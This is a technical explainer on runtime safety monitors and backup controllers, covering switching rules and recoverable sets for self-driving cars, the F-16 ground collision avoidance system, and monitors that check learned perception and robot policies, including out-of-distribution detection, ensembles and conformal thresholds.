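A vehicle can leave this set before it breaks any rule. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state.

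For a car heading straight at a stationary obstacle, the set has a simple formula. A car that brakes at a constant rate *b* from speed *v* stops after *v*²/2*b* metres, so it is recoverable as long as the gap *d* satisfies

*d* ≥ *v*² / 2*b*.

With braking of 6 m/s², a car at 20 m/s needs 33.3 m and a car at 10 m/s needs only 8.3 m.

The recoverable set depends on both the vehicle and the backup function. A backup that can also steer into an empty lane can save the car in some states where braking alone would fail. Control theorists use the term "viability kernel" for the largest set that any controller could achieve. A real backup usually covers less, because designers keep it simple enough to verify.

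### The switching rule

The monitor must hand over to the backup before the car reaches the edge of the recoverable set, because it checks only at intervals and the brakes take time to respond. Suppose it checks every *T* seconds, and the backup takes effect *D* seconds after a check. If the monitor lets the primary function continue now, the backup cannot take effect for another *T* + *D* seconds. The primary function is in control until then, and since nobody has fully verified it, designers have to allow for any command that the engine and steering can carry out. The monitor should therefore hand over now if the worst that the primary function could do in that time would take the car out of the recoverable set.

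This rule keeps the system safe from one check to the next. After a successful check, the system will remain recoverable for *T* + *D* seconds, whatever the primary function does. If the next check also succeeds, this period extends by another *T* seconds. If it fails, the backup takes effect *D* seconds later, just as the earlier period ends, so it starts from a recoverable state. This guarantee depends on the first check succeeding, so the vehicle must not set off until it does. A monitor that has already received some of the upcoming commands can use them instead of assuming the worst case, which allows a smaller margin.

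For the car, let τ be the total delay *T* + *D* and *a* the strongest acceleration possible during it. The required gap is

*d* ≥ *v*τ + ½*a*τ² + (*v* + *a*τ)² / 2*b*.

If a car moving at 20 m/s accelerates at 2 m/s² during a 0.3 s delay, it travels 6.1 m and reaches 20.6 m/s before braking starts. Braking at 6 m/s² takes another 35.4 m, so the car needs about 41.5 m in all. On a wet road, where it brakes at 4 m/s², the braking distance grows to 53 m and the total to about 59 m. Designers who forgot the delay would set the dry-road threshold at 33.3 m, and in the worst case the car would hit the obstacle at almost 10 m/s.

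The next table shows what happens in the worst case when the designers' figure for braking is right and when it is wrong.

| Braking the designers assumed | Braking the road allows | Hand-over threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 41.5 m | Stops just short of the obstacle |
| 6 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 41.5 m | Hits the obstacle at 11.9 m/s (43 km/h) |
| 4 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 59.1 m | Stops just short of the obstacle |
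| 4 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 59.1 m | Stops with 17.7 m to spare |

The monitors in both rows run the same code, and the one in the second row evaluates its formula correctly. A proof that the code implements the switching rule would apply to both. The crash happens because 6 m/s² is the wrong value for that road. The guarantee therefore depends on every number in the formula: the worst friction, the strongest acceleration, the longest delay, and the largest error in the measured gap, which designers have to add to the threshold.

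Designers could always assume that the road is wet, but the car would brake about 0.9 s earlier than necessary on a dry road. Estimating friction during the drive would avoid most of this early braking, but an estimate that is too high would produce the case in the second row of the table.

### Three ways to find the set

Few systems have a recoverable set as simple as that of a car facing a wall. In Simplex designs, engineers traditionally find the set using Aleksandr Lyapunov's stability theory. They look for a function of the system's state that behaves like energy and can only fall while the backup is in control.

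Hobbs and colleagues work through an example with a mass on a damped spring, whose position *x*<sub>1</sub> and velocity *x*<sub>2</sub> must both stay between −1 and 1. They use the function

*V* = 1.2*x*<sub>1</sub>² + 0.2*x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + 1.1*x*<sub>2</sub>².

The backup applies an acceleration of −*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>. Under this control, *V* changes at a rate of −0.2*x*<sub>1</sub>² − 2*x*<sub>2</sub>², which is never positive. A system that starts inside the ellipse *V* = 1 therefore cannot leave it, and the whole ellipse fits within the permitted square. During operation, the monitor only has to compute *V*, which takes a few multiplications, and switch to the backup slightly before *V* reaches 1.

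However, the ellipse covers only about 69% of the square and leaves out states from which the backup would succeed. If the mass is at rest at position 0.95, the backup would bring it safely to the centre, but *V* is 1.08 there, so the monitor would intervene needlessly. For a complicated machine, any suitable function is hard to find. Software can search for one when the equations of motion are polynomials, but the search takes a moderate to large amount of computation.

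Another method, reachability analysis, computes all the states the system can reach under every command and disturbance the model allows. Before release, engineers can run it backwards from the forbidden states to find the states from which the backup cannot avoid reaching a forbidden one. The remaining states form the recoverable set, which the engineers store as a table. The table can follow the set's true boundary much more closely than an ellipse can, but it becomes very large as the number of variables grows. With 100 values per variable, two variables need 10,000 entries and six need a trillion.

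Traffic has far more than six variables. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff counted 63 for a road with five lanes and ten other road users. With only 20 values for each, they calculated that there would be about 10<sup>82</sup> distinct situations, so nobody can compute such a table in advance.

The alternative is to compute only what the present situation requires, during operation. The monitor simulates the backup function from the state the system could be in when the backup takes over. It checks that the simulated motion breaks no rule and ends in a small set of states that the designers already know to be safe, such as standing still. Because of this end condition, a simulation of a few seconds can establish safety for an unlimited time. The method also adapts easily to new conditions. For example, a monitor that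 detects a wet road can use a braking deceleration of 4 m/s² in its next simulation. But prediction errors grow with the length of the simulation, and a simulation that computes separate moments could miss a brief violation between them. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the two approaches combine well, because the simulation can be shorter if engineers find a larger safe set in advance.

A single simulated path shows only one possible future, so to allow for wind, sensor errors and other drivers, the monitor has to compute all the possible paths together and finish on time. Vanderbilt University's *Runtime (Online) Verification of Autonomous Systems with Real-Time Reachability* (2021) describes a method that encloses the possible states in boxes, with one interval for each variable, and has a guaranteed maximum running time. The method considers only how the vehicle moves and doesn't analyse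 the learned component. In the demonstrations, a vehicle follows waypoints while the software projects one set of future states for normal control and another for degraded thrusters.

The number of nearby road users changes constantly, and so does the computing load. Gruber and Althoff, in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, handle this by starting with a coarse model that overestimates where other road users could go, then refining it for as long as time allows. If time runs out, the car may brake unnecessarily, but it won't overlook a danger that the model covers. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) still lists the trade-off between a realistic model and fast computation as a major limit. It suggests running the analysis only intermittently on a quiet highway, while the car remains in a set of states already known to be safe.

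### Checking motion plans on the road

The planning software in a self-driving car usually produces a trajectory, a path with a time attached to each point, so a monitor can check the next few seconds of driving as a whole. Althoff and Dolan demonstrated this in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University (*Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, 2014). Althoff and others at the Technical University of Munich then developed the method into a safety layer that works with any planner.

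Planners generally predict only the most likely motion of each nearby vehicle. The safety layer of Pek, Koschi and Althoff computes every place that each vehicle could legally reach. At first it assumes that no vehicle will reverse in a lane, accelerate beyond a set speed or move into a lane for oncoming traffic. If a driver breaks one of these rules, the layer drops that assumption for that driver.

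These regions grow quickly, and after several seconds they can cover the whole road, so almost any long plan would fail the check. The layer therefore verifies only the first part of the intended plan, followed by a fail-safe manoeuvre such as braking or swerving onto the shoulder. It also computes the space the car could occupy, allowing for steering errors and sensor noise. The car may drive the combined trajectory only if this space never overlaps with those regions.

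While the car drives the first part, the layer looks for a new combination. If it finds one in time, the car never performs the old fail-safe manoeuvre. Otherwise, the car performs that manoeuvre, which is already verified and stored in a separate memory in case the computer fails. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses the same step-by-step argument for cars whose view is partly blocked.

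In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff determine the latest point on the intended trajectory at which a collision-free escape still exists, and start the fail-safe manoeuvre there. The manoeuvre must end in a state from which the car can remain safe indefinitely. They tested the method on a BMW 7-series, in some cases replacing the planner with random steering and acceleration commands. They also measured how often the system would intervene in recorded city traffic, and concluded that it could drastically reduce accidents without making the car overly cautious.

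Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, called the resulting guarantee "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. This is weaker than guaranteeing that the car is never in a collision, because a driver who runs a red light can still hit it. Pek and Althoff mention as an advantage that the manufacturer could prove after a collision that someone else had broken the rules. Such proof helps with liability but does not protect the passengers. The guarantee also assumes that the sensors detect every obstacle as soon as it comes into view.

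Another line of work in Munich concerns the hardware and timing of such a checker, called the Supervisor. *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) proposed it for software that changes often and includes learned components. The example was the motion planner of an autonomous race car, and the tests used simulated scenarios and data from the full-scale vehicle.

In *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025), Moller, Neher and colleagues put a Supervisor on its own small processor, separate from the powerful computer that runs the planner. The Supervisor rejects trajectories that the car could not physically drive, such as a turn tighter than the steering allows. They also limited the time between valid trajectories, because a car that receives valid ones too rarely cannot respond to a sudden change. They cite a benchmark response time of 100 milliseconds for a self-driving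 car, compared with 700 to 1,500 milliseconds for a human driver.

The small processor took 1.1 milliseconds on average to check a trajectory, and never more than about 1.2 in the main comparison. A desktop computer averaged 0.17 milliseconds, but its slowest check took 1.5, almost nine times its average. The longest delay matters more than the average for the switching rule, so the small processor is the better choice.

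These times do not yet include the most demanding computation. In July 2025 the Supervisor did not check for collisions with other road users, and its fallback and time-limit logic were unfinished. Moller and colleagues found the processor too weak for a full reachability check and planned a simpler test for overlapping boxes. Their result shows that basic checks can run predictably on small hardware, but the Supervisor could not yet protect a car in traffic.

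### Automatic ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which rescued the unconscious student pilot over Arizona in 2016, has a much longer record in service. The primary function it backs up is a human pilot. It is designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

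The F-16 had six warning systems before Auto GCAS. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that these systems had not changed the accident rate per flight hour. Pilots who had lost consciousness or their sense of direction could not act on a warning. Warnings that came too early annoyed other pilots, who ignored them or switched them off. A pilot's account on the website Fighter Sweep describes an older system that gave false alarms and usually gave its real warnings late or at very low altitude. Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues argued in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (2011) that any further large reduction in accidents would require a system that takes control.

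Auto GCAS uses the simulation method. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. In flight, the system finds the aircraft's position by satellite and inertial navigation, scans the map ahead, and builds a profile of the highest points. It constantly computes the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. When that path meets the terrain profile plus a buffer, the system shows converging chevrons on the pilot's display, sounds a warning and takes over. It rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity (5 g), then returns control once the aircraft will clear the ground. The pilot can pull harder, and the first pilot the system saved reached 7 g.

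A trigger at a fixed altitude would be much simpler, but the height needed varies too much. If an aircraft dives at angle γ and speed *v*, and pulls 5 g at once without losing speed, it descends by a further

(*v*²/*g*) ln[(5 − cos γ)/4],

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and ln the natural logarithm. At 400 knots this gives 37 m for a 15-degree dive and about 510 m for a 60-degree dive, before adding any time for the roll. A trigger at 510 m would constantly interrupt low flying, while one at 37 m would be useless in a steep dive. The F-22 programme nevertheless adopted the recovery manoeuvre with a preset altitude, and left out the terrain scan.

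Auto GCAS took decades to reach service. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, the system worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force stopped the programme because of an analysis of accident data. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the analysis lacked flying hours, so nobody could calculate accident rates from it. After adding them, he found that most deaths in fighters occurred because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated. Combat and mechanical failure caused fewer. Testers then flew 103 flights, finishing in 2010, and made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. By the usual formula for failure-free tests, this supports a failure rate below about one in 560 recoveries at 95% confidence, provided the tests resembled real emergencies. That rate would be far too high for a flight control computer, but Auto GCAS has to make a genuine rescue only about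 once a year.

#### Why "prevent collisions" comes last

The developers of Auto GCAS ranked their requirements as "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions", in that order. Putting collision prevention last makes sense because the system can't protect pilots who switch it off. In a study during development, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch it off.

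The developers therefore had to define a nuisance precisely. They used the time available, which is how much longer the system could wait and still avoid the ground. In a 1995 study that Hobbs and colleagues describe, pilots flew towards the ground at many speeds and angles and started a recovery when they felt they had to. They also rated the timing and their own anxiety. From this the researchers set a limit of 1.5 seconds. An alert pilot would already have acted by then, so an automatic recovery that starts with less time available does not interfere. Burns told Air Force Magazine that the team designed the system to act with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds left, which is too late for a person to recover but early enough for the computer.

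The "do no harm" requirements forbid the backup from starting a recovery when a part it depends on has failed. With a faulty navigation unit, for example, the backup might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The backup must also stay inactive when the aircraft is too slow to pull up. For low-level missions, pilots can choose a mode with smaller buffers, which gives less protection but fewer interruptions.

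#### Lives saved so far

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the latest official count, 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, lists 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of the company's Israeli division gave the same figures as a minimum in December 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The laboratory's figure may be older, since its *congressional report commends afrl for life saving collision avoidance technology* gave 11 pilots and 10 aircraft when the latest rescue dated from July 2020.

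Both counts exceed the 10 lives that, according to Shapiro, the Air Force had expected the system to save over the F-16's remaining service life. The laboratory also states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of crashes of this type. The rescue counts leave out needless interventions and failures to act, so they are good evidence that Auto GCAS saves lives but weak evidence for the 98% figure.

Other air forces are still installing it. Israel will fit it to its F-16s, and Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the US Navy was about to begin with its Super Hornets and Growlers. In Taiwan, where an F-16 crashed into the sea in January 2026, completion has slipped from 2026 to 2028. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 explains that the older aircraft have analogue flight computers, which technicians must first convert to a hybrid of analogue and digital (*F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」*, 2026).

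### Too early or too late

Alert pilots pull up with at least 1.5 seconds to spare, while the Auto GCAS computer can wait until less than one second remains. Setting the takeover threshold between these two times gives few false alarms and few missed hazards.

City traffic often has no such gap. Drivers routinely pass within a metre or two of pedestrians who could step into the road, and a car that allowed for every possible step would hardly move. In their test scenarios, Pek, Koschi and Althoff assumed that pedestrians accelerate at no more than 0.6 m/s². At that rate, someone standing on the kerb moves 30 centimetres in the first second. A child running after a ball moves much further. A higher limit would cover the child, but the car would have to slow down for almost everybody on the pavement. Better switching logic cannot remove this trade-off. Designers can only reduce it with slower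 driving, shorter delays, stronger brakes or better predictions of what people will do.

Whether a missed detection or a false alarm is worse depends on the system. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with an elevator door, where failing to detect a person is serious and opening needlessly causes a delay of a few seconds. Fear of false alarms can also lead designers to make the backup wait too long. For example, the software in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 held back emergency braking for one second.

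How hard the backup manoeuvre brakes also affects when it must begin. Gentle braking is more comfortable but takes more road, so the monitor has to intervene earlier and more often. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* uses 4 m/s² as a compromise. At that rate, the car travelling at 20 m/s needs 59 m to stop even on a dry road, the same distance as hard braking on a wet one. Braking at 6 m/s² leads to fewer interventions, but each is rougher for the passengers.

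Designers also have to decide when the backup should give control back. If it does so as soon as the car is back inside the threshold, the primary function may accelerate and trigger the brakes again a moment later. Control then switches back and forth between the two, and the jerking wears out the machinery and alarms the passengers. A latched design avoids this by keeping the backup in control until a separate condition holds. Auto GCAS waits until the aircraft is on a path clear of the ground, and other systems wait for a person to reset them. Another solution is to correct each command gradually instead of switching abruptly.

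### When there is no safe stop

Braking to a halt works for a delivery drone that can hover and for most cars, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a highway creates a new hazard. Pek and Althoff therefore define the safe end of a manoeuvre as standing still in a designated area, so the car may have to keep driving until it reaches one. This shrinks the recoverable set, because the backup needs a clear path to the shoulder as well as room to brake.

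A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its backup can fly a holding circle. The monitor checks that the aircraft can reach the circle safely and that the whole circle is clear of terrain and forbidden airspace. Circling is safe only while the fuel lasts, so the designers also have to plan a landing.

Spacecraft can use orbits in the same way. Hobbs and colleagues describe a spacecraft that must keep a minimum distance from another one in a circular orbit. At the right relative speeds, it can switch off its engines and coast around the other craft on an ellipse twice as long as it is wide. If the minimum distance is 100 m, an ellipse 200 m wide and 400 m long is just large enough. In the model, the spacecraft stays on this ellipse indefinitely without using fuel, but any error in speed takes it off course. The backup therefore needs a margin around the orbit and a controller that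 steers the spacecraft back to it.

Sometimes a single manoeuvre is not enough. A heavily loaded C-130 transport aircraft may be unable to climb over a mountain, and Burns suggested that turning aside might suit it better. With several manoeuvres, a state is recoverable if any of them works, so the monitor can wait until only one would still work and then use it. The Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System, which was designed to keep fighters from hitting each other in training, chooses among nine manoeuvres.

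Each extra manoeuvre must be verified, and two backups can conflict. An F-16 that pulls up to avoid the ground could fly into the path of another aircraft, and diving to avoid that aircraft could make it hit the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory therefore combined the ground and air collision-avoidance systems, so that each checks its escape manoeuvre against the hazard the other covers.

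## Checking learned perception when no exact specification exists

The switching rules for cars assume that the monitor has the correct distance to the nearest obstacle. In traffic, that distance comes from a perception system, the software that turns camera images and other sensor readings into a list of nearby objects. Most perception systems now contain learned components. If a pedestrian is missing from the list, the monitor will apply a correct braking formula to the wrong object or treat the road as clear.

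Engineers cannot write a requirement for detecting pedestrians as they did for the drone. "Speed below 5 m/s" is a condition on one number, but there is no formula for deciding from a million pixel values whether an image shows a pedestrian. Developers therefore train a network on labelled photographs. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) add in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that engineers learn little about the safety of the whole system from rules about the network's internal values. The monitor also often uses the same camera as the network, so dirt on the lens can disable both.

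People have died because automated driving systems missed objects. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim et al., 2022) reviews four fatal collisions involving automated control for which investigators had published reports. In three of them, the system failed to detect a truck, a semi-trailer or a crash barrier in the car's path. In the fourth, in Tempe in 2018, the software kept reclassifying the pedestrian and ended up ignoring the person's presence.

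### Unfamiliar, wrong and dangerous

The most common check is out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs that differ from the training data. Dario and colleagues built a simple version that measures an image's brightness, colour saturation, variety of pixel values and number of edges. It rejects the image if any of these is more extreme than in nearly all the training images. Other versions compare the network's internal values for a new image with those stored during training.

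A network trained on summer images may still find every pedestrian on a snowy street, and it may miss one on an ordinary sunny day, so detecting unfamiliar images is not the same as detecting errors. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured how much this difference matters. They knew which test images came from outside the training data, so they simulated a perfect detector that rejected exactly those. They counted how many of the network's errors it would catch in 54 scenarios, which combined two networks with 27 sets of unfamiliar images.

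When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the median share of errors caught was below 93%, and the missed errors were on familiar images. The share was lower still when the images were blurred, brightened or manipulated by an attacker. Even the first figure would probably be lower on an ordinary drive, because new kinds of object are rare there and more of the errors would come from familiar scenes.

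The perfect detector also rejected many correct answers. One network classified 93.7% of small photographs of animals and vehicles correctly, and 80.4% after Guérin and colleagues doubled the brightness factor. Rejecting all the brightened images would discard four correct answers for every error. Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the ranking changed when they scored the monitors on catching errors instead of catching unfamiliar images. A developer who relies on the usual benchmarks may therefore choose the wrong monitor.

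Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checked the operating domain by comparing the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted approach path. The second was the unfamiliar-input check described above. The third compared the network's internal values with those it had produced for correct detections in training. The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data, and the network was wrong on 20.2% of the images. The first three columns of figures below are percentages of all images, and the last column is calculated from them.

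| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Errors among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Unfamiliar input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three together | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

The network was wrong on 21% of the images the unfamiliar-input monitor rejected, hardly more than the roughly 20% expected from rejecting images at random. Together, the three monitors caught almost half the errors but rejected 41% of all images. The network was still wrong on about 18% of the images they accepted. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors with so many false alarms are not ready for safety-critical use. They used a strict definition of error, counting any predicted outline that overlapped the true one by less than 70%, so some of these predictions might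 have been good enough for landing.

The unfamiliar-input monitor did much better on deliberately damaged images. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images and the monitor rejected every one. The monitor of internal values caught errors on only 4.7% of all images, perhaps because the noise disturbed the values it relied on. But the unfamiliar-input monitor also rejected every image with medium blur, although the network was right on 58% of them. This makes it a reasonable way to detect a broken camera, but a poor way to catch ordinary mistakes.

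Monitors can also learn from the network's own failures. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tests how well monitors predict when a widely used object detector will miss a person in everyday photographs. It scores them on how well they rank failed images above good ones, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Three established methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs scored between 52.5 and 54.3. A new monitor, trained on labelled examples of the object detector's successes and failures, scored 92.9. It compares the object detector's internal values with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model, and warns when the two do not match.

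At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images that this monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all images. The monitor does not find the missing people, so a backup function must still handle the rejected images. The advantage shrank on unfamiliar material such as sketches, cartoons and bad weather, where the detector found 34.2% of people in accepted images and 29.1% without the monitor. Zimmermann and colleagues claim in their conclusion that the monitor reaches 85% on such material too, but their results table contradicts this. Running a second large network also takes time, and they have not yet measured the delay.

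*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes a monitor for traffic-sign recognition that warns when the pattern of active neurons did not occur in training. It warned on 4.58% of inputs, and the network was wrong in 54.54% of those cases. Guérin and colleagues later improved monitors of this type simply by building them without the training images that the network gets wrong. For one monitor, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77% with no visible increase in false alarms.

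Most perception errors are harmless. In recordings of Waymo's cars, Bansal and colleagues counted 93,030 labelled vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, counting each one once per frame. Only 7,565 of them, about 8%, could have collided with the car in the time it needed to stop. A network could miss a parked car behind a wall for a minute without putting anyone at risk. It could also have excellent average accuracy and still fail on an object the car could hit. A safety monitor therefore needs to weigh each error by the object's position and motion, which the usual accuracy figures ignore.

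### Uncertainty estimates

Most networks attach a confidence score to each answer, and the simplest monitor rejects answers with low scores. Dario and colleagues note that networks are often overconfident when they are wrong, so a high score is weak evidence. An ensemble, a group of networks trained separately for the same task, gives a better estimate. If the networks disagree, the answer is doubtful. Running one network repeatedly with randomly chosen neurons switched off takes less computation.

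*A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation in the data itself, as in a coin toss. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, and it is the only one of the two that more data can reduce.

An ensemble of networks can help to separate uncertainty caused by an ambiguous image from uncertainty caused by too little training data. Suppose five networks each give a probability of about 0.5 that a blurred shape is a pedestrian. Their agreement indicates that the image is ambiguous, so collecting more photographs like it will not help much, but a better camera might. If two networks give 0.95 and three give 0.2, the average is again 0.5, but the disagreement suggests that the training data contained too few similar cases. The car should slow down in both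 situations, but developers can use the difference to decide what to fix.

Comparing the five networks can't reveal a mistake they all make. If none of their training photographs showed a person in a wheelchair, all five may confidently report that the road is empty when a wheelchair user is crossing it. An ensemble trained on one set of photographs therefore protects much less well than five independent detectors would.

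### The conformal guarantee

An uncertainty score needs a threshold, and conformal prediction is a way to choose one with a known false-alarm rate. It requires no assumptions about how the network works or how its scores are distributed.

Suppose a monitor scores each run of a robot, with high scores for suspicious behaviour. Engineers record *n* successful runs, called calibration runs, and sort their scores from smallest to largest. They want a threshold that a new successful run's score will exceed with probability at most α.

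The one assumption is exchangeability, which means that every order of the *n* + 1 scores, the old ones and the new one, is equally likely. Independent runs under unchanged conditions satisfy it. The new score is then equally likely to rank first, second, or anywhere up to last among all *n* + 1, so the probability that it ranks *k*-th or lower is *k*/(*n* + 1). It exceeds the *k*-th smallest calibration score only if it ranks above *k*-th. With the threshold at that score, the probability of a false alarm is therefore at most

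1 − *k*/(*n* + 1).

To keep the false-alarm rate at or below α, engineers choose the smallest whole number *k* that is at least (*n* + 1)(1 − α). Tied scores can only lower this rate.

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful runs and α = 0.05. Here *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α) = 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores. A new successful run has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring higher than all of them. With 18 runs, *k* would round up to 19, but there would be only 18 scores. A false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would require at least 999 successful runs.

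A robot's score changes throughout a run, and successive moments are too similar to count as independent samples. The usual solution is to keep only the highest score from each run. A run contains a false alarm if and only if its highest score exceeds the threshold, so the same argument applies to the whole run. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) derives this guarantee for runs up to a fixed maximum length. A longer run would have more opportunities for a false alarm.

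The method also works for object detection. Engineers can measure how much each predicted outline must be enlarged to contain the whole object, and use the conformal threshold as a margin for new outlines. The enlarged outline contains a new object with probability at least 1 − α, and the motion planner can treat the enlarged area as occupied. The margin accounts for errors in an object's position but not for objects for which the network predicts no outline.

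The guarantee limits false alarms on successful runs but not missed failures, so even a monitor that produced random scores would satisfy it. The limit holds only on average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. With 19 runs and α = 0.05, there is about a 14% chance that their threshold has a true false-alarm rate above 10%.

Averages over conditions can hide more serious problems. If nine drives in ten take place by day, a margin that covers 99% of objects by day and only 59% by night still covers 95% overall. Engineers can calibrate separately for day and night, but they need enough data for each. Exchangeability also fails when the environment changes, which is when a robot's owner would most want the monitor to work. For example, a threshold calibrated in the robot's old kitchen carries no guarantee in a new one with different lighting.

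### Failure detectors for learned robots

Much of the recent work with conformal thresholds concerns robot policies, which are learned programs that turn camera images into movements. For these policies, it is unclear what counts as failure. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give the example of a robot told to wash a cup. Its gripper may close without securing the cup, or it may complete every washing movement without getting the cup clean.

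The surgical study compares several ways to detect failures. One detector measures how much three policies disagree about the next position. Another uses the error of a model that predicts what should happen next. A third gives a general vision-language model descriptions of the task and its possible failures, then sends it one video frame per second and asks it for a yes-or-no judgement. Almost a second can therefore pass before the third detector receives an image of the failure.

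To score these detectors, the researchers marked when each failure began. An alarm counts as a detection only if it comes at or after that moment, and any alarm during a successful run is false. The detection delay runs from the start of the failure to the completed alarm and includes computing time, so engineers could add it directly to the delay in the switching rule.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) measures warning time differently, recording when the alarm came as a fraction of the longest run, so an alarm at step 40 of 100 counts as roughly 0.4. It also warns that this number can mislead, because a detector that raises an alarm at the first step of every run has a perfect detection time but is useless. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures it flags and the share of successes it leaves alone, is only 50%.

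An alarm that counts as early by this measure may also come too late. If the robot started to drop a glass at step 30 of 100, an alarm at step 40 looks early, but the glass is already on the floor. The delay between the start of the failure and the alarm is more informative. For a safety monitor, the best measure would be how much time remains after the alarm before the backup function can no longer prevent harm.

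The number of test runs limits what any of these scores can establish. The surgical study used 20 successful runs for each task and, on real robots, 10 failed runs for each type of failure. At 95% confidence, a detector with a perfect result on such a test could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to 14% or miss up to about a quarter of failures. The thresholds also allow frequent interruptions. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a warehouse robot that completes 200 successful runs a day would stop needlessly about ten times. The flow-based study sets its threshold at the 90% mark, which would mean about 20 needless stops. That may be acceptable where a stop does little harm, but a surgeon would be unlikely to tolerate it.

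### Consistency over time and between sensors

Engineers cannot exactly define "pedestrian", but they can write exact rules for some symptoms of perception errors. Cars do not vanish between two frames or turn into bicycles, and a runway does not jump sideways. A monitor can check for sudden disappearances, changing labels and impossible sizes without a correct answer to compare against. In the Tempe crash, the changing labels would have been a clear symptom. These checks cannot catch a truck that the network misses in every frame, because the network's output stays consistent.

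Comparing sensors can expose such a steady error. If a camera reports an empty road and a radar reports a large object 40 metres ahead, at least one of them is wrong. The comparison does not show which, so the monitor must either brake for what may be a false alarm or ignore what may be a real obstacle. The comparison also works only to the extent that the sensors fail independently. Two cameras behind the same dirty windscreen may agree because neither has a clear view.

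### NASA's runway study

NASA researchers combined several of these checks in a system that steers an unmanned aircraft along the centreline of a runway. A network receives images from a camera on the wing and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. A simple controller uses these two estimates to steer.

The statistical tool SYSAI was first used to find the conditions under which the system worked. It ran the aircraft in a flight simulator, fitted a statistical model to the results, and then chose the most informative starting conditions for the next runs, especially those near the boundary between safe and unsafe runs. Choosing runs this way saved a lot of time, since each took about three minutes.

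He, Schumann and Yu (2022), in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, used the tool to test limits on how far the aircraft could stray from the centreline. With a limit of 30 feet almost every run failed, with 40 feet about half succeeded, and with 50 feet all of them did. Runs that started to the left of the line succeeded more often than those that started to the right, possibly because of a problem with the training data, the camera's position or the controller. The width of the runway has to set the limit, because an aircraft that meets a looser limit may already be leaving the runway. The statistics then show from which starting positions the aircraft can stay within the limit.

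These results supplied the numbers for the temporal logic rules that the R2U2 monitor evaluates during operation. One rule is meant to raise an alarm if a heading error above 10 degrees persists for about ten seconds. At an assumed 5 m/s, an aircraft with a 10-degree error drifts almost 9 metres sideways in ten seconds. The published formula requires the error to stay above 10 degrees until it is at most 8. Taken literally, it also raises an alarm at 9 degrees, where neither condition holds, even if the aircraft is turning back towards the line. The monitor should also get the heading from a separate instrument, because it could miss the error if it relied on a network that misjudges the heading.

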